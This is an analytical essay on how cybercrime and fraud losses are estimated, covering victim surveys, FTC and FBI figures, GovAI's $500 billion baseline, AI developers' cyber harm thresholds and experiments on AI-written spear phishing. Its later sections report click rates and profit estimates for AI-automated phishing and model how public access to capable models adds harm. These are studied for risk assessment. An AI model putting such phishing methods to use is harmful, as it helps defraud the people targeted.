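The Australian Institute of Criminology tried to measure the full cost to individuals of hacking, malware and similar attacks on computers. For *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021), Teunissen, Voce and Smith surveyed 11,840 adults in May 2019. Of these, 1,838 belonged to a panel recruited through random telephone numbers. The other 10,002 were volunteers from a commercial panel that offers rewards, and statisticians weighted their answers to make the combined sample more like the population.

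The estimated total was A$3.5 billion a year. Victims lost A$1.9 billion directly and spent A$0.6 billion dealing with the consequences, and the public spent A$1.4 billion on prevention. The researchers subtracted the A$0.4 billion that victims got back.

Most of the direct losses came from "computer access crimes", in which someone gets into a device without permission and takes or uses information. The mean loss was A$5,033 and the median A$300, a ratio of almost 17. The largest loss was A$215,000. Since the average respondent stood for 1,668 adults, that answer would add

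A$215,000 × 1,668 = A$359 million

to the national total at an average weight. That is about a fifth of all the losses from computer access crimes and a tenth of the A$3.5 billion.

The answer may be true, but Teunissen and colleagues do not mention calling the person back to check. They describe the total as conservative because many victims could not recall an amount. Only 171 of the 305 victims of computer access crimes who had lost money could say how much. So the study meets the demand for medians and maximums but does not report checking the largest claims, and missing answers lower the total by an unknown amount.

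### Medians in six European countries

Riek and colleagues designed their survey with the 2011 criticism in mind. In 2015 interviewers telephoned random numbers in Germany, Estonia, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom, and surveyed 6,394 adult internet users. The researchers added 256 victims to the sample, then gave victims' answers less weight to compensate. The sample included 1,242 victims of seven kinds of crime over five years, of whom 712 had lost money.

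One person's reported loss of €30,000 still made up over two-fifths of the total lost to scams, if about 63 scam victims lost money, as the study's percentages imply. That loss raised the mean to €1,078, while the median was €176.

The researchers dealt with such answers by fitting a smooth curve to the losses and using the median of the curve instead of the mean. For scams in Germany, the expected loss for each internet user over five years is then

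5.0% who were victims × 45% who lost money × €198 ≈ €4.50

Adding the other six crimes brings the total to about €19. Using the sample means instead gives €24 for scams and about €76 for all seven crimes, four times the earlier total.

The lower figure is steadier, but it is not an estimate of total losses. Riek and colleagues thought their results could safely be read as upper bounds, because they had asked only about each victim's worst incident and applied those losses to lesser ones. But replacing means with medians lowers the estimate, probably by more than this raises it.

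The choice between medians and means also explains much of the gap between European and Australian estimates. Direct losses in the Australian survey come to about A$97 (roughly €60) per adult a year. The German figure is under €4 with medians and about €15 with means, so using means narrows the gap from sixteenfold to fourfold. The remaining gap is large, especially as the Australian survey excluded people whom scammers had tricked into giving away information.

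Some findings hold under either choice. Germans spent more on protection than they lost to these crimes, if the time they spent protecting themselves is valued at the median wage. By the study's own estimates, victims in most of the six countries also lost time worth more than the money they lost. But the sample was too small to give separate loss figures for each country, and for extortion and PayPal theft, there were fewer than 15 victims each with a loss to analyse. The fieldwork alone cost a high six-figure sum in euros, which helps explain why nobody repeats such surveys every year.

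### Dividing by a reporting rate

A cheaper approach is to take the complaints and correct them for the victims who stayed silent:

estimated losses = reported losses ÷ share of losses that victims report

The FTC took its reporting rates from a study of nine of its own legal cases. Company records listed the customers, so the researcher could check how many of them had complained. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0% had done so, and in cases with a higher average, 6.7%. Applying those rates to the losses reported for 2024 gives

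$154 million ÷ 0.020 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size made up 93% of the reported money. The FTC therefore made a second calculation, which assumes that victims report every loss of $10,000 or more and gives $31.3 billion. The first estimate is more than six times as large, and the difference comes entirely from the assumed reporting rate for these large losses, which nobody has measured. The table uses the FTC's formula with other values for that rate.

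| Assumed reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | Estimated US fraud losses, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.7% (FTC's upper estimate) | $196 billion |
| 14% | $104 billion |
| 25% | $67 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 100% (FTC's lower estimate) | $31 billion |

A reporting rate of 100% is certainly too high. The upper estimate is probably too high as well, because people in the nine cases reported more often when they had lost more, and that tendency may well continue above $10,000. ABA Banking Journal (2024) gave the FTC's adjusted figure for 2023 as $158.3 billion. The rise from that figure to $195.9 billion is not separate evidence that hidden losses grew, because the correction multiplies the losses victims report.

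The FTC published its range with a clear warning, but its later testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gave only the upper figure, saying that losses for 2024 "could be as high as $195.9 billion". Mendoza and colleagues then wrote that the FTC estimated real losses at close to $200 billion. An upper limit based on an untested assumption was now being presented as the estimate, much as Detica's caveats were dropped when its report was launched.

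The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) divides the FBI's $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024 by a single reporting rate, the BJS's 14%, to get $119 billion. The FTC's rate of 6.7% would give $248 billion. The federation's update for 2025, reposted by beSpacific as *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), puts the cost at $148.2 billion, about seven times what victims reported.

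Both versions apply one rate to small and large losses. The FBI's total also includes billions of dollars in losses from business email compromise, and there is no reason to expect a company's finance department to report at the same rate as a member of the public.

The United States has no official total to compare with these figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a government-wide estimate and a common definition of scams. According to the GAO, the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

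### The $442 billion for the world

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a nonprofit with corporate members, put worldwide scam losses at $442 billion in 2025. Its estimate comes from a survey of about 46,000 adults in 42 countries, or roughly 1,100 per country. With samples that small, one respondent's reported loss can add billions of dollars to the figure for a large country. Readers can't judge the total without knowing how much of it came from the largest reported losses and whether anybody checked them.

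The alliance's figure a year earlier was $1.03 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI were rising quickly at the time, so the drop of more than half much more likely reflects a change in the sample or method than a real fall in losses.

The $442 billion global total has the same problems as the surveys it is built from, and it also fits badly with the FTC's upper estimate. If Americans lost $196 billion, they would account for 44% of the world's losses with about 4% of its people. The FTC's lower estimate would make their share 7%. Americans are richer than most people and attract many scammers, so a share between these two is plausible, but the comparison can't show which of the totals is wrong.

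| Source | What it counts | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | Losses that victims chose to report | Too low, especially for ransomware |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | Offences against people in private households | Small for common crimes; omits companies |
| BJS identity theft surveys | Victims and their losses | Either way for money; fairly reliable for the number of victims |
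| Teunissen and colleagues | Individuals' losses, repair costs and prevention | Either way; one answer may supply a tenth of the total |
| Riek and colleagues | Typical losses multiplied by how often they occur | Too low if read as total losses |
| Traced ransoms | Payments to addresses linked to gangs | Too low, most of all for the latest year |
| FTC adjusted range | Reported losses divided by assumed reporting rates | Lower end too low; upper end probably too high |
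| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | Survey answers scaled up to whole countries | Unknown, and possibly very large |

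## The 2026 baseline for cybercrime and the harm thresholds of AI companies

In March 2026, Lukosiute and colleagues estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They made the estimate for AI developers, some of whom have promised stronger safeguards for any model that could add enough harm to cross a threshold. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether that threshold represents a 1% increase in cybercrime or a doubling.

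### What the companies have promised

A *harm threshold* is a level of added harm at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm in dollars but bases its cyber thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, uses a much smaller dollar amount. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped cyber attacks from its policy in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for them.

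| Rules | What the cyber threshold refers to | Amount of harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | Uplift in high-impact attacks, with "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No figure in the threshold | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Not specified |
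| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Much the same capability, as the second of three tiers | $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths, from a single incident | Public resources, for the lowest tier |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold | None | None |

OpenAI therefore uses two amounts that differ by a factor of at least 200. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, xAI and California's AI safety law, SB 53, also use $1 billion, while Anthropic's original 2023 policy referred to hundreds of billions of dollars.

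These differences had consequences in April 2026, when OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had reached the "High" cyber threshold and added safeguards. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better in the same simulated attack on a company network, completing it in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did not trigger anything in Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold.

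The wording may change again soon. OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out its highest cyber level for Astra, then an upcoming model. Less than two weeks later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

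### How GovAI reached $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues began with 27 estimates of all or part of the cost of cybercrime. Seven were published figures, and the researchers calculated the other 20 themselves from surveys, complaints, cryptocurrency payments and similar data.

Most of the 27 cover only some crimes. Victims may also report a loss that their bank later refunds, and databases of known incidents contain mainly severe ones.

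The highest totals came from a 2018 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its three models put the cost at $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two calculate what companies would lose if attacks succeeded, without estimating how often they do. The second also counts every asset as exposed, and RAND gives a cornfield as an example. The third takes the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applies it to whole industries, as if every company had suffered an incident, which gives about 22% of world GDP. People often cite these figures as actual losses, which RAND wasn't trying to measure.

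Estimates scaled up from complaints also vary widely with the assumed reporting rate. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If that was 10% of their actual losses, multiplying by ten, and then by 3.8 to include the rest of the world, gives $631 billion. If it was 90%, the global total would be $70 billion.

The researchers built their own total from three parts. For businesses, they used a 2025 survey of a random sample of 2,180 firms by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Of these firms, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of that group had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or corrupted files. For the firms with a bad outcome, the worst incident cost £8,260 on average.

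43% × 16% × £8,260 ≈ £570, or about $730 per business

$730 × 3 × 1.43 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

The factor of 3 allows for incidents other than the worst one. The factor of 1.8 extends the estimate from private firms to public bodies such as hospitals, and 32 is the ratio of world GDP to British GDP. The study rounds the result to $200 billion.

For individuals, it used a survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles of about 10,000 American adults, conducted in the summer of 2020. Herley had co-written the 2011 paper that criticized cybercrime surveys. The 2020 survey described six crimes in plain language, from undelivered goods to bank and card fraud. Losses averaged $49 a year per person, including people who weren't victims.

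$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

Here 1.25 adjusts for inflation, 0.30 is the six types' share of cybercrimes against individuals, and 3.8 is the ratio of world GDP to American GDP.

The third part is defence, and market research firms estimate that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on cybersecurity in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues could not check the methods behind these figures. They took $200 billion as a midpoint and counted only the half that they assumed paid for prevention, because the business survey already includes the cost of repairs.

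The three parts add up to $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The interval reflects the researchers' judgement of their own uncertainty, and they show no calculation for it. The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, lost trust in online services and harm to national security. Their definitions also exclude time when staff cannot work because of an attack, but the £8,260 figure includes some of it.

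### How well the parts hold up

Both surveys are far better than the ones behind the trillion-dollar totals, but their loss figures still come from a small number of respondents. If the sample matched the published percentages, about 150 British firms had a cost to report (43% × 16% × 2,180). Their costs add up to only £1.2 million. One more firm with a £1.2 million loss would nearly double the average, and therefore the $200 billion figure, unless the survey gave that firm less weight than the others.

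Such a loss is quite possible. The survey collected costs from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, a category that includes some with over 100,000 employees. A typical sample will miss the worst incident at a giant company, so its average is more likely to be too low than too high. The British department warns against extrapolating its cost figures.

The factor of three is an even larger source of doubt. If the worst incident were a firm's only cost, the business total would be $60 billion. The average firm that noticed any attack had about 20 in the year, and if each cost as much as the worst, the total would be $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues reasonably expect the true total to be nearer the low end, since one bad incident usually accounts for much of a year's losses, but no data show that the factor should be three rather than two or five. The factor of 1.8 is probably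 too high, because it is based on government spending, which is 44% of British GDP, and much of that money goes on pensions and benefits rather than on running organisations that someone could hack.

In the American survey, bank and card fraud supplies $38 of the $49. About 1.1% of respondents had lost money this way, or some 108 people, with an average loss of $3,546. The scaling gives each of their answers enormous weight:

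$1 ÷ 10,000 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $420,000

Every dollar a respondent reported adds about $420,000 to the world total, so a single reported loss of $100,000 adds $42 billion. The study gives the average loss for each crime but does not show how much of that average came from the largest reported losses.

The calculation is also inconsistent. The table of inputs gives the share of crimes that the survey covered as 14%, but the formula below it uses 30%. The printed result is $240 billion, whereas the formula gives $207 billion with 30% and $444 billion with 14%. Lukosiute and colleagues describe 14% as the share in 2024, after cryptocurrency and investment fraud had grown. If 14% is right, the total for all cybercrime would be close to $750 billion.

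Dividing by even the correct share of incidents would give a poor estimate of the missing losses, because it assumes that crimes outside the survey cost as much per victim as those inside it. Investment fraud made up about two-fifths of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and its victims tend to lose far more than people whose parcels never arrive.

Scaling by GDP from two rich countries could instead overstate the global total. Americans' share of orders at the illegal pharmacies whose accounts leaked was three times their share of world GDP. If they suffered half of the world's individual losses, the multiplier would be 2 instead of 3.8, and the estimate would fall from $207 billion to $109 billion. The study also cites evidence that companies in and around Russia suffer less ransomware than the world average, perhaps because many of the gangs operate from there.

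The national figures behind these totals look plausible when compared with other evidence. The estimate for individuals implies that Americans lose about $54 billion a year, within the FTC's range of $31 billion to $196 billion. The estimate for businesses implies that private firms in Britain lose about £2.4 billion. Detica's figure for British business was £21 billion, but four-fifths of that was intellectual property theft and espionage.

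Lukosiute and colleagues also made two estimates based on what criminals earn. For the first, they multiplied an estimated 370,000 to 500,000 people forced to work in scam centres by the monthly quotas that escaped workers had described, $25,000 to $50,000 each. That gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year, though workers may seldom have met their quotas. For the second, they used the ransoms that gangs demand to release a worker, assuming that a gang would ask for what the worker could earn it, and got $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The two ranges don't overlap, so they can't confirm the $200 billion estimate for individuals, and forced workers are only some of the world's scammers.

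The baseline is therefore useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It makes $10 billion or $10 trillion hard to believe, but a careful person could defend $250 billion or $900 billion with the same data.

### How much uplift reaches a threshold

The required increase is the threshold divided by the baseline:

| Added harm per year | Baseline $100bn | Baseline $500bn | Baseline $1tn | Baseline $10.5tn |
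|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.95% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Lukosiute and colleagues emphasise the 20% figure, calling it a relatively modest increase that AI could cause by making existing crimes more efficient, without any new kind of attack. If the baseline is the $10.5 trillion projected by Cybersecurity Ventures, an increase of less than 1% would reach the threshold.

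The 20% figure depends on reading "hundreds of billions" as $100 billion. Taken literally, OpenAI's phrase means at least $200 billion, which would require a 40% increase.

It also assumes that everything in the baseline grows with crime, but spending on defence may not. Without that $100 billion, the baseline is $400 billion and the required increase is 25%.

Google's threshold concerns "high impact cyber attacks", but most of the $200 billion lost by individuals comes from ordinary fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues include fraud because police forces worry about AI-enabled scams and because criminals use data from hacked companies to commit it. Those are good reasons to count fraud as cybercrime, but they don't make the theft of a card number a high-impact attack. If only business losses count, adding $100 billion would take a 50% increase in those losses.

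The baseline covers a year of many small crimes, while the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and in OpenAI's newer framework applies to a single incident. A model could add $50 billion a year in $5,000 frauds without meeting that threshold. OpenAI's older framework may exclude such harm too. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a danger has to meet, including being "immediate or irreversible". Lukosiute and colleagues accept that cybercrime may not be a catastrophic risk in the companies' sense, but argue that developers may still have to consider it under the European Union's code of practice for AI, which refers to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and doesn't require a single disaster. That reading is open to dispute, since most fraud is not sophisticated.

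### Would any useful software cross the line?

An absolute harm threshold is easy to reach when the baseline is very large. If the baseline is $10.5 trillion, software that raises cybercrime by one part in 10,500 reaches a $1 billion threshold. Email, translation software and instant bank transfers have surely all raised it by more than that. A threshold that puts them in the same class as an expert hacking tool doesn't help a developer decide which models need safeguards.

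Replacing the inflated total with $500 billion weakens this objection but does not remove it, because $1 billion is still an increase of only 0.2%. A $100 billion threshold does distinguish between products, because few tools could plausibly raise all cybercrime by a fifth, and a tool that did would deserve attention however useful it was.

A percentage threshold would not depend on the baseline, but even a 5% increase, which sounds small, would cost victims $25 billion a year on GovAI's figures. A sensible rule also has to consider benefits. Society tolerates email fraud because email is worth far more than the fraud costs. AI's benefits include better defence, and Lukosiute and colleagues think its net effect on cybercrime could even be favourable, though large companies may gain most of the protection while small firms, hospitals and poorer countries face the new attacks.

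They also argue that the omitted harms strengthen their case, because a larger baseline would need a smaller percentage increase to reach any threshold. This follows only if AI increases those harms too. Adding $300 billion of stolen trade secrets to the baseline would lower the required increase from 20% to 12.5%, but a model that helps with card fraud and not with stealing trade secrets would be no more dangerous than before.

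In the security industry, nearly everyone who published a cybercrime total gained from a high one. With AI, a developer that wants to avoid restrictions benefits from a low baseline, while a campaigner for strict rules benefits from a high one, so each side has a reason to check the other's arithmetic.

### Telling a 20% rise from ordinary growth

If AI raised cybercrime by 20%, the existing statistics probably wouldn't show it. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025. That could be 5% ordinary growth and a 20% effect from AI, since 1.05 × 1.20 = 1.26, or it could all be ordinary growth. A 20% effect that built up over four years would be even harder to notice, because it would add less than 5% a year.

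The British business survey avoids changes in reporting but is too small to help. Suppose the standard deviation of firms' costs is five times the average, which is about what a mean-to-median ratio of 5 implies if the costs follow a log-normal curve, a common model for losses. With 150 answers, the typical error in the average is

5 ÷ √150 ≈ 41%

and the typical error in the change from one year to the next is about 58%. To bring that down to 10%, so that a 20% rise stood out, each year's survey would need about 5,000 firms with a cost to report. At the rate in the 2025 survey, that means questioning some 73,000 businesses instead of 2,180. Nobody could detect a 0.2% increase this way.

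Even a survey that large would not show how much of a rise was due to AI, because offenders everywhere gained access to chatbots at about the same time. The baseline may also already include some of AI's effect, since the British survey dates from 2025 and the spending figures from 2024, while Google's threshold refers to a world without generative AI.

Lukosiute and colleagues recognise that the totals are too uncertain to isolate AI's contribution from them. They propose choosing a set of typical crimes, weighted by the damage each does, and watching each for signs of AI use. These signs could include AI-written code in malware, discussions on criminal forums and changes in how many people fraud gangs employ. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from a given crime by, say, 20%.

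This would replace one uncertain measurement with many smaller ones and an expert judgement. The advantage is that critics could dispute the evidence for one crime at a time. But most of the proposed signs show only that criminals are using AI, and a gang may adopt it to save on wages without stealing more than before.

### A common threshold built on the baseline

Anterola and colleagues used the $500 billion four months later in a proposal for minimum thresholds that all developers would share. They call it an order-of-magnitude anchor and note that it does not match the legal definition of harm. They divide it among ten kinds of attack, each with a number of attempts, a success rate and a cost per success. For the theft of passwords by phishing, the baseline is

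80 million attempts × 10% × $10,000 = $80 billion

They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public over the internet, leads to 20% more attempts and that 12% of these extra attempts succeed:

16 million attempts × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year, or 13.6% of the baseline. This total does not include any benefit that existing attackers get from AI. If their success rate also rose to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion.

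The researchers chose the inputs and adjusted the ten baseline amounts until they added up to $500 billion. The split therefore contains no new evidence about which crimes cost the most. It also treats the whole sum as damage from successful attacks, although $100 billion of it is spending on prevention. Removing that spending proportionally would reduce the $67.9 billion figure to about $54 billion.

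The result depends heavily on who can use the model. The table shows the added harm per year at the middle and both ends of GovAI's interval.

| Who can use the model | Baseline $100bn | Baseline $500bn | Baseline $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Anyone can use it online | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
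| Vetted customers only | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |

Anterola and colleagues compare these amounts with $1 billion, while acknowledging that SB 53 applies that figure to a single incident. They are most confident that public access exceeds this threshold, because the whole interval lies above it. But with a baseline of $500 billion, any uplift above 0.2% exceeds $1 billion, and they assumed an uplift many times larger. The model's hacking ability has little effect on the result. In their sensitivity check, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, simple malicious software and other common crimes. That is still far above $1 billion, as the objection about useful software predicts.

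The researchers judge that defenders also already use AI most against those common crimes, but the calculation doesn't subtract any harm that defensive AI prevents. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from these crimes, about $18 billion would remain. The low figures for vetted customers depend on assumed rates at which checks keep criminals out, which Anterola and colleagues treat as targets for an audit. To lower the estimate from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a company's safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them, and nobody has shown that any existing system does this.

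The proposed threshold is based on the simulated attack rather than on these dollar amounts. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the attack from start to finish at least once within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have since done so. An outside tester can repeat the experiment, and the threshold would stay the same even if the cost of cybercrime turned out to be half or double GovAI's estimate.

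## Fraud: counting losses to AI and testing what AI adds

A simulated break-in can show whether a model is able to hack a company. No such test exists for fraud, because whether a fraud succeeds also depends on how victims, banks and hired accomplices behave. Estimates of what AI adds to fraud come from forecasts, victims' complaints and small experiments on volunteers.

### Where the $40 billion comes from

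In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and speech, could enable fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. It gave the growth rate as 32% a year, which falls a little short:

$12.3 billion × 1.32⁴ = $37.3 billion

Reaching $40 billion takes about 34% a year.

Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion must cover nearly all the online crime losses Americans reported in 2023, whether or not AI was involved, because the FBI's total for that year was $12.5 billion. Deloitte's staff scored each of the 26 crime types in the FBI's complaint data for AI risk, then assumed a growth rate for each type. Auto Finance News nevertheless presented both the starting figure and the forecast as "losses tied to gen AI". That would mean AI was already behind almost all reported online crime in 2023,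 the first full year after ChatGPT came out.

Estimating AI's contribution would require subtracting a forecast of fraud without AI, which Deloitte did not give. Past growth does not support its case either. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, about 57% a year, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period. The 32% annual growth that Deloitte forecast would have been a slowdown from that rate. Biometric Update reported that Deloitte's conservative scenario was about $22 billion, which implies growth of 16% a year. The $18 billion difference between the two scenarios comes entirely from assumed growth rates.

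As a forecast of total losses, Deloitte's projection has been close so far. Two years of 32% growth would have brought losses to $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. The projection has been less accurate for business email compromise, Deloitte's example of a crime that AI could make much worse. In an "aggressive" scenario, Deloitte projected that losses to AI-enabled email fraud would reach $11.5 billion by 2027. If losses had grown steadily towards that figure from $2.7 billion in 2022, they would have passed $6 billion by 2025, but victims reported $3.0 billion. Total losses kept pace with the forecast mainly because of investment fraud, and the forecast doesn't show how much of that fraud was due to AI.

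A later, narrower forecast from Deloitte covers authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. It puts US losses at $8.3 billion in 2024 and $14.9 billion in 2028, or $18.2 billion in 2028 if AI-driven fraud outpaces defences. The $3.3 billion difference between the 2028 scenarios still doesn't measure AI's contribution, because Deloitte expects AI to drive much of the growth in the lower scenario too.

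### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI published its first breakdown of AI-related complaints in April 2026. It counted 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, which is 2% of all complaints and about 4% of all reported losses. A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone has evidence that the offender used AI.

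The count misses every victim who didn't notice the AI. The victim of a good voice clone, for example, may believe for months that the caller was real. But the count includes people who merely suspected AI because a photograph looked too perfect. It can also include frauds in which AI was only the bait, such as an investment in an "AI trading robot" that never existed, and frauds in which a real AI tool played a trivial part, such as drawing the logo on a fake website.

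| Crime | Complaints that refer to AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Copyright and counterfeiting | 63 | $10.1m | 38% |
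| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the money but only a fifth of the complaints. The copyright row is a reason for caution about the whole category. It would be odd if AI were behind 38% of copyright and counterfeiting losses but only 1% of business email compromise losses. Some of the 63 complainants may have been objecting to AI products that copied their work, which would not be AI-enabled fraud. A single large claim could also account for most of the $10.1 million.

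The 26 rows in the FBI's full table don't add up to the total. They contain 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses, so about 8,900 complaints and $95 million are missing. According to the appendices, each complaint has one crime type, and staff can apply the AI label only after choosing that type, so every complaint with that label should appear in some row. The FBI's main table of crime types has a similar gap, since its rows contain only 768,452 of 1,008,597 complaints. Perhaps some complaints have a type that the FBI doesn't print. The shares in the table above could shift somewhat if the missing complaints were added.

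The FBI draws one inference from these numbers that they can't support. Investment complaints with a reported AI link came to $632 million, a small part of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and the FBI treats this gap as proof that many victims fail to notice AI's role. The gap would look the same if AI had played no part in the other $8 billion. Measured by losses, the share of investment fraud in the AI category is

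share with AI × share of those victims who mention it + share without AI × share of those victims who mention it anyway

and very different combinations give the observed 7%:

| Losses that really involved AI | Victims of AI fraud who mention AI | Other victims who mention AI | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 0% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 7.3% |

The FBI may well be right, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied gangs that befriend or court people online and then steer them into fake investments. From late 2024 they asked 34 insiders, including trafficking survivors and managers, about AI, and all 34 described daily use of ChatGPT. The insiders were not a random sample, but if their gangs are typical, AI now plays some part in most of the $7.2 billion that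 Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025.

### Losses that involve AI and losses that AI causes

Even a perfect count of losses to frauds that involve AI would not measure how much AI adds to those losses. Suppose a gang steals $10 million a year through fake investments. It replaces its old translation software with a chatbot and steals $10 million again the next year. The count would include the full $10 million, although AI added nothing to the losses. If the gang steals $12 million instead and nothing else has changed, AI added $2 million, a sixth of the total.

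In general, if AI raises the losses from a set of frauds by a proportion u, the share that it caused is

u ÷ (1 + u)

An uplift of 20% would mean that AI caused $105 million of the $632 million in losses, and an uplift of 100% would mean it caused $316 million. AI caused the whole $632 million only if none of those frauds could have succeeded without it. An estimate should also allow for victims who would have lost the same savings to a different scam a few months later.

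A few cases come close to the extreme in which nothing would have been lost without AI. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, which are synthetic copies of a real person's face or voice. Few gangs could have staged that call without AI. But fraudsters had been getting large payments for years by posing as executives over email, so some money might have been lost anyway. Cases this large can also make yearly figures unstable, since one more like it would nearly double the business email compromise row in the FBI's table.

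AI can also cause losses in frauds that don't involve it. If a chatbot saved a gang's workers two hours a day and they spent those hours phoning people, the victims would have no reason to mention AI in their reports. So the $893 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the harm AI caused.

### Phishing experiments

An experiment can supply the comparison that complaints lack, because researchers decide who receives which message. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 112 volunteers received one of four kinds of email. Between 19% and 28% clicked the link in a generic phishing email, and 30% to 44% clicked in one written by GPT-4. Emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant, had a click rate of 69% to 79%. The rate was 43% to 81% when GPT-4 was combined with the rules.

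A year later the gap had closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for each person in two of the groups, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email. The published percentages imply these counts:

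| Email | People who clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic spam, lightly adapted | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The uplift depends on which row serves as the baseline. People were more than four times as likely to click on AI emails as on generic spam, but no more likely to click on them than on emails written by experts. The groups were small, so the 95% margin of error on the difference between AI and the experts is about 28 percentage points either way, and AI could have been considerably better or worse. Much stronger models have since been released, and they may write better emails than the experts did.

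For 2024, the clearer gain was in cost. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to investigate one target and write a personal email by hand, while the AI tool did the same job for roughly four cents. From this Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They estimated the income from each email as

chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money × $136

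For AI emails, the middle assumption gives 53.8% × 2.35% × $136 = $1.72 per email. An offender who spends one minute on each email sends 60 an hour and gains $66 an hour after subtracting costs and the American wage they could have earned elsewhere.

The calculation assumes that the human experts spend half an hour on each email, and finds that they lose $31 an hour. But in the experiment, they wrote one email, about a research opportunity open to all disciplines, and sent it to everyone in their group. If the half hour is spread over 25 recipients, each email takes 1.2 minutes and the experts make a profit of $52 an hour. The 50-fold gain comes from a more favourable case, with Russian wages and a high chance of getting money from each click, in which AI earns $339 an hour and the experts earn $6. With the same correction, the experts earn about $285 an hour, and AI earns about a fifth more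 than they do.

Heiding and colleagues point out that one email would not suit a large and varied list of targets. AI offers a real saving when the targets have little in common, but a much smaller one when an offender can write one good message to all the students at a university or all the customers of a bank.

The 2.35% is the weakest number in the calculation. Nobody had measured how often a click on a phishing link leads to a theft, so the researchers used the rate at which legitimate websites turn visitors into customers. At American wages, the AI phisher loses $11 an hour with the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%, and makes a profit of $310 an hour with the highest, 7.9%.

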